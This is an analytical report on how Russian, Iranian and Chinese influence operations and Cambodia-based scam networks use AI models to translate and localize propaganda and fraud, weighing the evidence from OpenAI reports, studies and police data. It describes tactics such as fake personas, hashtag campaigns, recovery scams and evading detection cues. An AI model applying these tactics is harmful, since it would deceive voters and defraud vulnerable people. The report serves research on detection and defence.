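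Russian operators paid local people to produce much of their local content. Using the invented persona of Mia Clark, they ran the Social Research Center, which claimed to study relations between India and Latin America. They hired researchers in the region, who interviewed experts and wrote reports, apparently without knowing that they worked for Russians. Lautman (2026) notes in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* that the centre published more than 60 articles, many of which contained original research. OpenAI saw a resemblance to PeaceData, a false news site that hired freelancers in 2020. Six years later, Russian operators had a far better writing tool but still found it worthwhile to pay local researchers, who could approach experts under their real identities.

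The operation's widest-reaching hoax began in Lima. The operators posed as a regional education authority and emailed schools, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera led a Ukrainian nationalist movement that sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews, and many Poles revile him for it. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event had taken place. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested denying entry to people who professed support for Bandera. The emails had to convince head teachers in Lima, but the choice of Bandera contributed more to the Polish reaction than the way the emails were written.

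Other fakes used local detail in the same way. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, describes a recording in which the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador seemed to insult Ecuadorians. In another, which circulated during anti-government protests in Bolivia, a supposed employee of the state water company claimed that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and shut off the water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied the claim.

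According to Lautman, the operators exaggerated some results in their reports to superiors and took credit for events they had played no part in. But OpenAI confirmed that the articles about the Peruvian schools had appeared.

### Followers and newsrooms

The operations mostly did poorly on social media, apart from "Fish Food", which could draw on large existing accounts. Several did better when real publications carried their material.

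| Operation | Social media | Pickup elsewhere | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop News" | About 1,900 followers each on YouTube and TikTok, 172 on X; YouTube videos averaged 5,100 views | None found | Two |
| Burke Institute | Few views for typical posts; Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers | Possible conference appearances | Three, lower end |
| "Fish Food" | Many accounts with tens of thousands of followers | No mainstream coverage found | Three, top end |
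| "Trolling Stone" | Pages with a few hundred followers, single-digit reactions to most posts | Regional news sites in Argentina | Four, low end |
| "No Bell" | One page with about 3,000 followers, three with almost none | News sites in several African countries | Four, low end |
| "Dark Clark" | Fake clips that drew fact-checks | News reports in Peru and Poland, official denials, a politician's response | Five |

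This pattern is partly due to the scale itself. An article on a regional news site is enough for Category Four, however few people read it. "Trolling Stone" therefore outranks "Fish Food", which almost certainly reached far more people but stayed in Category Three despite a tweet with 150,000 views. According to NPR, however, OpenAI judged that the "false front" campaigns aimed at established media had apparently reached a wider audience than those that relied on fake accounts.

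Good prose may matter more for placing articles than for tweeting, because an editor has to approve each article. The Iranian campaign gives this some support. Its operators prompted mainly in Persian, invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish articles and pitches to editors. They placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had helped them produce language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and that a similar operation would have struggled much more a few years ago. His judgement is informed, but no one has compared how often editors accepted polished and unpolished pitches.

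Operators can also get content onto news sites by paying for it or by exploiting technical flaws. OpenAI could not establish how the "Trolling Stone" articles reached Argentinian outlets. A list of services that a "Fish Food" user drew up for Rybar's clients included paid publications in French-language media, and an outlet that is paid to run an article may not care much about how well it is written. "Stop News" appeared to have partnerships with several British websites, which was largely why OpenAI put it in Category Three in 2024. VIGINUM, the French government agency that tracks foreign digital interference, and other researchers then showed that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had exploited technical flaws to add content without the websites' knowledge, and OpenAI lowered the rating of "Stop News".

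Almost all the evidence on how these operators used AI comes from OpenAI, whose model they used. Outsiders cannot read the prompts, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in showing both that it catches abuse and that its model's text was not decisive. OpenAI also sees only part of the work. "Stop News" used other companies' tools for its videos, and the Chinese campaign against Japan's prime minister apparently went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help plan it. Outside checks, such as VIGINUM's correction and the Council on Foreign Relations' inquiry among its own experts, cover who was deceived and how far the material spread, but don't show how much the model's writing helped.

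### One site before and after it adopted AI

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines DCWeekly, a site with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. Until 20 September 2023, the site copied articles from other sites, mostly The Gateway Pundit, an American hyperpartisan site, and the Russian state broadcaster RT, and changed little except the name of the source. From that day, its articles had new wording but the same facts, quotations and pictures as stories published elsewhere. The operators had forgotten to delete some of the AI model's notes. One named GPT-3, a long-obsolete OpenAI model, and another said the article favoured Republicans and Trump "in accordance with the provided context".

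The researchers collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Output had dropped in the two months before the switch, so the researchers used the busier period before that drop as the baseline to avoid overstating AI's effect. The operators might have hired staff or changed their plans at the same time, and the researchers had no figures for the cost per article. Even so, this is better evidence of higher productivity than anything in the OpenAI cases.

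The site's subjects also changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, a classifier's average score for whether an article mentioned guns rose from 0.29 in June to 0.69 in October, and its score for crime rose from 0.61 to 0.83. Both increases remained after the researchers accounted for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel. They also sorted the text into 28 topics and measured the mix of topics within each article. The average topic diversity score rose from 0.29 to 0.45, but this doesn't show whether the site as a whole covered more topics.

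The change in sources is easier to interpret. Localization gave the operators more stories to use. When they could only copy, they depended on outlets that already had the slant they wanted. With a model, they could take a story from Fox News, or translate one from Russian state media, and ask for the cynical tone of a partisan American site.

Wack and colleagues tested persuasion by randomly choosing ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and assigning 880 American adults to read from one set or the other. Participants rated on five-point scales how far they agreed with an article's main claim and how credible they found the website. Both sets raised agreement substantially above the baseline. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers of both sets rated the site almost equally credible.

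The two sets may not have been equally persuasive, since the survey could have missed a small difference. The survey also did not measure what localization adds to a translation, because the older articles were already in fluent English, many of them written by Americans for Americans. A fairer test of localization would have compared the AI versions with literal translations from Russian, which the site had not been publishing.

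DCWeekly probably ran the rewritten news mainly to look like a working newspaper, so that its operators could plant invented stories among the real ones. They planted more than a dozen, mostly about Ukrainian corruption. One claimed that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, including members of the US Congress.

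## Chinese campaigns aimed at Japan, Taiwan and other audiences

In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user asked for help planning a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's first female prime minister. She had publicly criticized the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. OpenAI, which linked the user to Chinese law enforcement, reported that its model refused. At the end of the month, the user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on the campaign. Based on that report, the campaign appeared to have started without ChatGPT's help.

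### A hashtag and its correction

The plan had six parts. Operators would post and amplify negative comments about Takaichi, attack her position on immigration, complain about the cost of living, accuse her of far-right leanings, stir up anger about American tariffs, and spread positive comments about conditions in Inner Mongolia. For the immigration part, the user suggested that operators pose as foreign residents and send complaints to Japanese politicians from fake email accounts.

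The status report covered the first five parts but left out Inner Mongolia, which had apparently provoked the campaign. Perhaps the operators thought few Japanese readers would care about it, whereas people in Japan were already debating prices and immigration. Choosing which grievances to use is also a form of localization, and it requires knowledge of Japanese politics more than fluent Japanese.

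According to the status report, the operation had asked Japanese influencers for support and launched a set of hashtags, one of which means "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI found small numbers of posts with this hashtag from late October on X, Blogspot and Pixiv, a Japanese illustration-sharing site. One meme showed Takaichi pasted into a photograph of the head of Issuikai, a nationalist group, and claimed the two had met in secret. Another, about American beef imports, had a Japanese caption but a Chinese title, which would have made a Japanese reader wonder who had posted it.

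In November a second hashtag appeared alongside the same memes, with the same meaning but in more idiomatic Japanese. The difference seems to be a single character, the particle *no*, which links nouns roughly as "of" does in English. Chinese can often leave out such a link, so the first version may have been a word-for-word translation of a Chinese phrase. One YouTube channel posted the same video of Takaichi under an English title on 27 October, under the first hashtag on 6 November and under the second on 18 November. OpenAI inferred that the same operators had updated their slogan.

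The campaign evidently launched its main slogan before anyone with good Japanese had approved it, and the mistake took up to three weeks to fix. The correction shows that the operators could get idiomatic Japanese, but not how they got it. A Japanese-speaking colleague, an influencer or a language model could have supplied the missing particle, and no source establishes which tool, if any, produced either version. OpenAI thought the posts had not come from its own models. The user wrote that teams in their province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. OpenAI could not confirm this, and nothing connects either model to the hashtag. The correction did not reach everyone. On 19 November, a day after the YouTube channel switched, an X account posted five tweets with the old form.

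Hardly anyone saw either version. By 28 November, no copy of the YouTube video had more than four views. The tweets and Pixiv posts typically drew no reactions, and the most successful meme on Pixiv had 108 views. The audience was too small for better Japanese to have made a measurable difference. However, the user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days, so OpenAI may have missed posts that did better.

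Low reach seems to have been normal for this user's unit, which counted more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of the posts, or 0.3%, drew more than 300 shares or comments. Most honest posts don't reach that threshold either. But the figure is more believable than most operators' figures, because an official reporting to superiors has little reason to understate success.

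### Posing as Americans, Hongkongers and immigrants

OpenAI has described three other Chinese operations that wrote for several audiences at once. In each, it banned the ChatGPT accounts involved.

| Operation | Languages of the posts | Who the accounts posed as | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Nine-emdash Line" | English and Cantonese | Barely developed personas with stock photographs or default usernames | Breakout Category Two |
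| "Data Center Bandwagon" | English and Chinese | Americans of various backgrounds, including Chinese immigrants | No meaningful spread found |
| "Tech and Tariffs" | Mostly English, with Chinese, Italian and Japanese | Ordinary X users | Breakout Category One |

OpenAI's *Operation "Nine–emdash Line"* (2025) describes an operation whose users wrote posts in English against the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos, and about environmental damage that they blamed on Vietnam. The name combines the em-dashes in the posts with the "nine-dash line", which China uses to mark its claim to most of the South China Sea. English is an official language of the Philippines, so the posts about Marcos needed no translation to reach Filipinos. The posts about Vietnam were presumably for foreign readers, since the Vietnamese mostly read Vietnamese.

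For Hong Kong, the users asked for large sets of comments in Cantonese, which people there speak and often write informally online. The comments attacked pro-democracy figures such as Jimmy Lai and Agnes Chow. In one case, an operator criticized two activists from one account, then had ChatGPT write a reply praising them, which a second account posted. The operator may have been trying to make the thread look like a real argument, but every reaction to the original tweets came from the network.

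The operators put much less effort into the accounts than into the languages. They reused hashtags and pictures from earlier Chinese operations. Philstar.com, a Philippine news site, independently found part of the network. A Filipino reader might have found nothing wrong with a tweet's English but still distrusted an account with a stock photograph and no history.

The "Tech and Tariffs" campaign had the widest range of languages. Its users prompted in Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, and often asked for batches of short, colloquial comments, according to OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026). One user called the accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform. They also asked for political cartoons that showed Donald Trump but never Xi Jinping or any imagery of China. Leaving China out hides who benefits from the cartoon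 in any language.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes "Data Center Bandwagon", a campaign probably run by staff at a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. They asked for English comments and comic strips blaming data centers for higher household electricity bills. They used a local source, a regional American newspaper's report on an auction in which a grid operator secures future generating capacity. Their hashtags were less convincing, since they included #capacityauction and #datacentersuccess, which an American angry about an electricity bill would be unlikely to choose.

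The same users also posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers, clerks and investors. In these roles they wrote to a YouTuber, a former Chinese police officer living in America, and encouraged him to talk about American policy failures. OpenAI thought this tactic was new. The disguise suited them because a recent immigrant from China can write mainland Chinese, or imperfect English, without arousing suspicion. They still needed some knowledge of immigrant life in America, but had far less to imitate than someone posing as a retired teacher from Ohio. Russian operators made a similar choice when they invented a Norwegian-trained analyst for African newspapers.

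OpenAI has a direct interest in the June 2026 cases. Accounts linked to "Tech and Tariffs" had spread a false story that hackers had stolen ChatGPT users' data. OpenAI also needs data centers, so it gains if the public comes to associate complaints about them with Beijing. It did acknowledge that the debate was legitimate and that the operators had not visibly shifted opinion.

### Taiwan, where author and reader share a language

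A Chinese operator needs a translator to write for Japan but not for Taiwan, where people also read and speak Mandarin. The difficulty in writing for Taiwan is getting the local details right, which makes it an unusually clean test of localization as distinct from translation.

Taiwan uses Traditional characters and the mainland uses Simplified ones. Software can convert between them, but some Simplified characters correspond to several Traditional ones. For instance, the Simplified character 发 stands for both 發 ("to send out") and 髮 ("hair"), so a poor converter can write the word for hair with the wrong character. Vocabulary also differs. Software is *ruanjian* on the mainland and *ruanti* in Taiwan, and a video is *shipin* on the mainland and *yingpian* in Taiwan. A text with no grammar or spelling mistakes can therefore still be obviously foreign to Taiwanese readers.

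Investigators have relied on such signs for years. An official quoted by the Taipei Times (2025) cited Simplified characters and mainland phrases as evidence of Beijing's involvement in one stream of content. The mistakes continued in the campaign for Taiwan's local elections of 28 November 2026. BBC Verify and *The Reporter*, a Taiwanese outlet, investigated more than 500 fake videos attacking the governing Democratic Progressive Party (DPP). *九合一選舉倒數！BBC、《報導者》揭中國利用AI深偽技術介選台灣* (洪, 2026) reports that many accounts claiming to be in Taiwan slipped into Simplified characters. Most gave a location in mainland China or Hong Kong, and they posted mainly during office hours.

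Other operators have asked AI to remove these signs, and a few forgot to delete the request. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2026) describes Facebook posts that still contained instructions such as "enhance Taiwan local colloquial nuance" and a request to re-edit the text in Traditional characters. *China's Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing with AI* (Jao, 2026) describes a similar leftover instruction in a post from a Chinese content farm, a site that mass-produces articles to attract clicks. It asked for an article to be rewritten for a Taiwanese audience in Traditional Chinese, in at most 500 words. Somebody deleted the line within two minutes, but a team led by the political scientist Austin Wang found it in the post's editing history.

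These leftovers are better evidence of localization than anything in the Takaichi campaign, since they record a request to change the idiom of a text that Taiwanese readers could already understand. They don't show how well the model did this, and because they come only from people who made a mistake, they don't show how common the practice is.

Using the local language correctly may not be enough to persuade a local audience. OECD's *China Uses AI-Generated Deepfake Videos for Political Propaganda Targeting Taiwan* (2026) records videos in which young women presented as students at Taipei's Jianguo High School argued for unification with China. Their Taiwanese accents were realistic, but the school admits only boys, and viewers in Taiwan ridiculed the videos. Mainland operators can learn slang fairly easily, and one anti-dissident meme that OpenAI traced used "1450", a Taiwanese term for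 paid online commentators. Mistakes about local facts, such as which schools admit girls, are harder to avoid because the operator has to realize that there is something to check.

Some operators have instead localized the accounts and pages that carry a text. Meta, the owner of Facebook, reported in March 2026 that it had removed a network from China that used Taiwanese internet addresses and paid for part of its $15,000 in advertising in Taiwan dollars. Jao thinks people rather than AI coordinated it. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom organization, investigated Wubianjie, a Chinese marketing firm that runs lifestyle pages for Taiwanese readers. According to The Online Citizen's *Chinese marketing firm embedded pro-Beijing narratives in Taiwan lifestyle pages, RSF finds* (2026), the pages carry harmless content for long periods, switch to political messages at important moments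 and then switch back. One of them, "50 Plus Healthy Life", offers older readers wellness advice in Traditional Chinese. In March 2026 it published a long post on the American attack on Iran.

### How many Taiwanese people the posts reached

In November 2026, Taiwanese officials and Meta disagreed about whether there was a Chinese campaign on Threads, Meta's text-based network, to influence Taiwan's elections. The officials had flagged nearly 2,700 accounts. One official said that such accounts often began by posing as ordinary Taiwanese people interested in fortune-telling, then criticized the government and said they would not vote. Meta removed the accounts but replied that most had no followers and that none had posted about the elections, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan tells Meta thousands of China-linked accounts seek to influence elections* (2026). Perhaps the operators were saving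 the accounts for later, or the official was describing different ones. A government report on 2,400 of the accounts found that 74% listed China as their location, so most did not pass convincingly as Taiwanese.

The Takaichi video had four views, but other findings point to a much larger audience. Taiwan told Meta that about 260 accounts had spread more than 2,150 AI-generated videos, which drew 2.35 million interactions. After the vote, Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group, identified suspected China-linked accounts on Threads that mostly criticized the DPP. CNA's *Suspected China-linked Threads accounts targeted Taiwan polls with thousands of posts* (2026) reports that posts from 100 of them attracted more than 25 million views. That averages over 250,000 views per account.

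The shared language may well have helped, since an operator who already writes Mandarin can join an argument within minutes and understand the replies. But the campaigns also differed in platform, size and timing, and an election draws attention to political posts whoever writes them. If some of the suspected accounts belonged to Taiwanese people who dislike the DPP, the Threads figure should not include views of their posts.

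### Interviews in Taiwan and India

In *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues asked people whose work involves political content how AI was changing it. The paper has the same main title as the study of DCWeekly but is a separate work. The researchers held 55 interviews with 72 people, 35 in Taiwan and 37 in India, and recorded 64 hours of conversation. They were in Taiwan from 20 December 2023 to 19 January 2024, around its presidential election, and in India in June 2024, just after voting ended. They found participants through experts and then through the participants' own contacts. One researcher coded all the transcripts by theme and consulted Taiwanese and Indian colleagues on the results.

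In Taiwan the team spoke to "defenders", such as fact-checkers, journalists and officials. Most had expected deepfakes (realistic fake recordings) of candidates but saw relatively few. They worried more about posts flooding discussions. When China launched a satellite, a mistranslated government alert called it a missile. Large numbers of slightly different AI-written posts followed, aimed at shaping how people understood the event. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, compared this to an attack that overwhelms a website with traffic.

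Daepp and colleagues conclude that AI helped propagandists mainly by making them more efficient. It let them work in languages they did not know, avoid detection and turn text into video. For example, an Indian influencer said that people who pay for a hashtag to trend used to risk exposure when the posts had similar wording. ChatGPT gave them more variety than a hired writer would. They still hired people to post, since labor was cheap.

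AI also weakened an important defence in Taiwan, where errors in converting Simplified to Traditional characters had long helped expose mainland authors. Ethan Tu, the founder of the research organization Taiwan AI Labs, had noticed another clue: some suspicious accounts were fighting with each other on PTT, a Taiwanese forum he had created, while also fighting in good English in the United States. He reasoned that real Taiwanese users could not translate so quickly and well. That clue has probably lost most of its value, since any Taiwanese person with a phone can now translate that quickly and well.

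Indian political consultants and influencers, whom the study calls "creators", were often open about using AI. They made songs in politicians' cloned voices and put the prime minister's face on a dancing rapper. Candidates authorized dubbed versions of their own speeches for voters who spoke other languages. One consultant, Ritwick Shrivastav, said his team had made an image of a candidate "more cartoony" so that viewers would know it was artificial. He thought the message still got across.

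They were open partly to protect themselves. After a deepfake of a Bollywood actress caused a scandal, the owner of one AI company feared for his business and began visibly watermarking his work. Others mentioned the risk of being prosecuted or of losing clients in a close-knit industry. An operator in China who writes for Taiwan under a disposable name faces neither risk. Taiwan can imprison people who spread deepfakes of candidates only if it catches them.

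The Indian creators needed localization as much as foreign operators did. Shrivastav, who is from northern India, couldn't read the languages of some regions where he worked, so his local staff used ChatGPT to send him translations in what he called broken English, which he could follow. Other creators adapted videos to the viewers' caste and occupation. AI remained weaker in many of India's smaller languages.

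The evidence for a contrast between the countries is weaker than it looks, because the researchers interviewed no creators in Taiwan. They learned about Chinese operators second-hand, from people whose job is to suspect them. The Indian creators were describing their own conduct to researchers from Microsoft and had good reason to emphasize its honest side. The interviews are also almost three years old, and later models handle Taiwanese usage and India's languages better. Even so, the study plausibly suggests that the same tool produced labelled cartoons in India and disguised comments in Taiwan because the Indian creators had reputations and clients to protect.

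### What the GoLaxy documents establish

In August 2025, Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University disclosed a cache of internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese data company. In an essay carried by The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), they argued that earlier operations around presidential elections had probably achieved little, because they relied on generic messages and mass targeting, and that GoLaxy was already running subtler operations. The Record reported that the documents total 399 pages. Vanderbilt's Institute of National Security has since published them in an archive, *The GoLaxy Documents*.

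A research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded GoLaxy in 2010. Defense One (2025) reports that the documents indicate the company has worked with senior figures in Chinese intelligence, the Communist Party and the military. Nobody has publicly confirmed that the government controls it directly. The Wire China's *GoLaxy in the News* (2025) notes that the company denies any affiliation with a government agency.

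GoLaxy's abilities are harder to judge. According to a New York Times article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the company publicly offers to collect data and analyze public sentiment, but claims in the documents that it can also change public opinion for the Chinese government by aiming messages at individual internet users with a "Smart Propaganda System" called GoPro. According to a Lawfare summary, the system collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and generates personas. The researchers think each persona is made for a single target, whereas older campaigns addressed broad groups such as single mothers in Michigan.

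A company that wants government contracts has every reason to exaggerate what its product can do, so these passages are evidence of what GoLaxy wanted to sell. The evidence of what it has done is thinner:

- **Hong Kong, 2020.** GoLaxy reportedly tracked 180,000 Twitter accounts to counter opposition to the new national security law, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1169*. Tracking is surveillance and need not involve writing anything. This was also two years before ChatGPT appeared, so the case says little about persuasion with current models.
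- **Taiwan, 2024.** The official whom the Taipei Times quoted in 2025 said that GoLaxy had used generative AI to study personal data from 5,000 Taiwanese, and that disinformation and deepfakes during the 2024 elections had put the results into practice. The official was relying partly on the Vanderbilt study, so this is not a fully independent confirmation.
- **The United States.** The Vanderbilt researchers found that the company was building profiles of thousands of Americans. A profile could be preparation for a campaign, or a sample to show a customer.

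The wider market for such services is better documented. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* uses procurement records and company websites as well as the leak to trace an industry that began with monitoring opinion inside China, became part of the party-state and later expanded abroad. The technology company behind "Data Center Bandwagon", which has provincial clients, fits this description. Chinese agencies would therefore plausibly pay for what GoLaxy offers, whether or not GoLaxy can deliver it.

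In November 2026, Vanderbilt researchers reported that China was using AI-generated personas to promote pro-Beijing views before Taiwan's local elections, according to a New York Times report relayed in Webindia123's *US report flags China's use of AI personas in Taiwan's local elections* (2026). Linking those personas to GoLaxy would require a technical trace or a match between a persona in the company's files and a live account. OpenAI made a similar match between a hashtag in a status report and posts on Pixiv. Investigators would still need to find out whether a persona made for one person persuades that person better than a generic post does.

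## Scams run across languages from Cambodia and elsewhere

Scammers find out whether their persuasion works sooner than people who run political personas, who rarely learn whether they have changed anyone's mind, because a scam target either pays or stops replying. In February 2026 OpenAI described two scam networks that very likely operated from Cambodia. "Date Bait" lured Indonesian men to a fake dating agency, and "False Witness" posed as American lawyers to people who had already lost money to fraud. Both fitted earlier public reports of Chinese-led criminal groups that run scam centres in Cambodia. OpenAI banned both networks' accounts.

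### "Date Bait" and the three stages of a scam

OpenAI divides scams into three stages. In the "ping", the scammer makes contact. In the "zing", the scammer stirs up a strong emotion, such as attraction, excitement about easy money or fear of a legal threat. In the "sting", the scammer takes the money. A single message can combine the first two stages, such as a text from a stranger who offers implausibly high pay for little work.

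For the ping, "Date Bait" used paid advertisements on social media. The scammers had ChatGPT write promotional texts for "Klub Romantis", supposedly a high-end dating and escort service, and targeted Indonesian men with keywords such as "golf", "yachts" and "fine dining". Men who clicked reached an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which offered them a menu of types of women and relationships, then sent them to Telegram.

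Those keywords are more specific to rich men than to Indonesian men. Another network in Cambodia had used golf to approach American men in medical jobs, so the same bait apparently suited men in both countries.

Automated software and human workers using ChatGPT both took part in the Telegram conversations. "Receptionists" wrote in increasingly romantic and explicit terms and invited the man to join a dating platform. There, a feed of AI-generated announcements congratulated invented clients on completing "missions" and winning prizes. Then a "mentor" took over and used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing him to complete tasks of his own. Each task cost more than the last. He might have to buy a "VIP card" or pay a hotel deposit.

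The scammers called the last and largest payment the "kill", and invented fees to get it. In one letter, they told a victim to pay 20.5 million rupiah because of a fictitious data error and promised him a bonus in return. (OpenAI converts this to $12,000, but at the exchange rate of early 2026 it was about $1,200.) Once a victim had sent as much as he could, they blocked him and marked the case as closed.

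ChatGPT also translated inside the office between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers. It produced daily reports that listed each victim, the staff who handled him and his estimated "kill" value. Staff who spoke Indonesian could presumably have written to the victims without a model. The managers may have gained more, since they could follow conversations in a language they did not speak and decide how much to demand from each man. OpenAI describes no request for Jakarta slang or other regional language. The case is therefore better evidence that ChatGPT helped managers supervise the work than that it made the Indonesian more convincing.

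The receptionist chatbot also saved labour by giving the first answers. The scammers therefore had less reason to put off sceptical men at the start, which Herley explains as a way to avoid wasted effort.

OpenAI thought the network was "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month", based mainly on what the scammers typed into ChatGPT. Their messages suggested that they may have been talking to hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either figure. The targets had not necessarily lost money, and a "kill" value is a forecast by staff who may want to impress a supervisor. Still, a gang has more reason to keep accurate internal records than a company such as GoLaxy has to describe its product honestly to customers.

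### "False Witness" and its imaginary lawyers

The operators of "False Witness" ran a recovery scam, in which scammers offer to help fraud victims get their money back and then defraud them again. They invented at least six law firms and promoted them through social media accounts and advertisements. One website posed as the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Visitors who tried to file a complaint there ended up talking to an impostor on Telegram.

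These scammers used ChatGPT most often to translate messages to and from their targets. Some requests went further and specified "American English", which helps to hide that the writer is foreign, or the style of a lawyer, which makes the writer sound like someone a client would trust. "Date Bait" had Indonesian speakers on its staff, whereas the people behind "False Witness" seem to have been unable to sound American without the model. They also used it to forge documents, including a membership card for the New York State Bar Association.

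They were less careful about American law. They told targets that the International Criminal Court supervised their work, but the United States is not a member of that court, which tries people for crimes such as genocide and does not recover money lost to scams. OpenAI found no evidence that the firms had state licences, and some of their street addresses did not appear to exist. The scammers also promised to charge nothing until victims had all their money back, then asked for deposits and a 15% "service fee" in advance.

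A calm reader could have caught any of these mistakes, but the scammers had chosen people who were unlikely to be calm and who might overlook the wrong court as easily as the wrong article before a noun. FBI officials warned that the scheme exploited victims' emotional state and their wish to recover their losses quickly, and that it targeted the elderly in particular. The scam is well confirmed, because the FBI and at least one real law firm that the scammers had impersonated issued public warnings. The size of the losses is less certain, though the scammers' messages suggest that some individuals lost thousands of dollars.

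### Translating both sides of a conversation

A scammer who relies on conversation must understand the target's messages as well as write to him. OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) describes operators in Cambodia, apparently Chinese speakers, who posed as young women and wrote to men in Japanese and English. They translated their own messages from Chinese and the men's replies into Chinese. Sometimes they gave the model a persona's name, education, job and hobbies and asked for a reply in the tone of a flirty young woman.

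Many of their attempts failed. Some of the men called the conversation a scam or asked the "woman" to leave them alone. The operators also replied to social media posts that were months or years old, which looks odd in any language. But single payments of thousands of dollars came up in other conversations, so some attempts probably worked.

OpenAI's *Task scam* (2025) describes another group apparently in Cambodia, which translated short messages between Urdu and English. The group offered people well-paid jobs, then told them to deposit their own money before they could collect their earnings.

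OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes a more elaborate use, in which scammers texted American phone numbers and invited the recipients to WhatsApp groups where about half a dozen accounts were discussing investments. One account posed as an expert and the others as investors with varying confidence and experience. The scammers had generated every part of the discussion and translated it from Chinese in a single block. Newcomers saw several people who seemed to trust one another, which may have been more convincing than messages from one fluent stranger.

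Most scammers asked for simpler help, such as translating a message. OpenAI concluded that they were mainly fitting AI into methods they already used. It also estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it for fraud. This may help people who receive a message in a language they read poorly, since they can ask about it in their own. But the estimate counts uses, not money, and one successful fraud can cost more than many correct warnings save.

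### Whether Japanese protected Japan

Phishing emails need far less translation than romance scams. The same email can go to a million people, so a gang could always have paid a Japanese speaker to translate one and used it for months. If AI has removed a language barrier, the effect should be larger in fraud that depends on long conversations.

Japan is nevertheless a prominent example of a country that AI has supposedly exposed to phishing. The Star's *Over 80 per cent of scam emails globally targeted Japan in May* (2025) relays a claim by Proofpoint, an American security company, that 81.4% of the scam emails it analysed that month targeted Japanese speakers. Proofpoint's Japanese branch said that generative AI had enabled criminals to "break through the language barrier". Proofpoint sells protection against such emails, and it had usable sender data for less than a third of the 770 million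 it counted. The Sun reports that the surge began around February 2022, about nine months before ChatGPT appeared, which fits poorly with AI as the cause.

Makiko Morisawa of Japan's National Consumer Affairs Center gives a similar account in FRIDAY DIGITAL's *AI-Driven Phishing Scams*. She says that phishing emails used to contain unnatural Japanese but now read much more naturally, and that more people fall for them as a result. Her work in the centre's consultation division puts her in a good position to notice the wording, but she is less able to tell who or what wrote the emails.

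The Council of Anti-Phishing Japan has a longer record. Takahiro Katō, who chairs its steering committee, presented the yearly numbers of phishing reports in the lecture *フィッシング詐欺の現状と対策* (加藤, 2026).

| Year | Phishing reports | Increase on the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 55,787 | |
| 2020 | 224,676 | 303% |
| 2021 | 526,504 | 134% |
| 2022 | 968,832 | 84% |
| 2023 | 1,196,390 | 23% |
| 2024 | 1,718,036 | 44% |
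| 2025 | 2,454,297 | 43% |

ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022. Reports grew about seventeenfold in the three years to 2022 and two and a half times in the three years after. Any protection the Japanese language gave the country was therefore already failing before chatbots could have had much effect. Older machine translation may have contributed. Growth sped up again in 2024, and better language models might be one reason. But the council counts reports rather than emails or victims, and people also send more reports when they learn where to send them.

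Katō shows messages in which the criminals reused the same text and changed only the company name, which takes very little new Japanese. The criminals impersonated 229 brands in 2025, 52 more than the year before.

In February 2026 phishing reports fell sharply. 加藤 credits the disabling of botnets (networks of infected devices) and malicious proxies (which relay criminals' traffic through other people's internet connections). Emails from China that had apparently passed through them fell from 69.7% of the total to 5.2%. Language models wrote Japanese just as well in February as in January, so the volume of phishing must have depended heavily on criminals' ability to deliver the emails.

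Worldwide figures also fit poorly with a general AI boom in phishing. APWG (2026), an international anti-phishing group, observed 3.8 million attacks in 2025, barely more than 3.76 million in 2024, while Japan's reports rose by 43%. The two organizations count different things, but criminals may have shifted their attention to Japan rather than sending more phishing everywhere. Possible reasons are that Japanese had become easier to write or that Japanese accounts had become more profitable to steal.

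The number of phishing messages is a poor guide to the damage they do. There is good evidence that criminals found a new source of profit in Japanese online brokerage accounts. Brokers had tightened the checks on withdrawals but, as Katō explains, still let anyone with a customer's ID and password trade shares. Criminals bought thinly traded shares at a low price, then sold them at a high price to customers' accounts that they controlled. Fraudulent trades in 2025 came to about 741 billion yen, according to the National Police Agency's yearly review of online threats, *令和７年におけるサイバー空間をめぐる脅威の情勢等について* (警察庁, 2026). This total adds purchases to sales, so it is not the amount that customers lost. Losses from credit card misuse, by contrast, fell by about 9% in the same year.

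### AI in police cases and in a laboratory

Japanese police have confirmed that a group in India used generative AI to translate into Japanese for a support scam, in which a false virus warning appears on the victim's screen with a telephone number to call for help. The suspects also used AI to pick targets and create the warnings. Indian investigators arrested six people in May 2025 after a joint inquiry with Japan.

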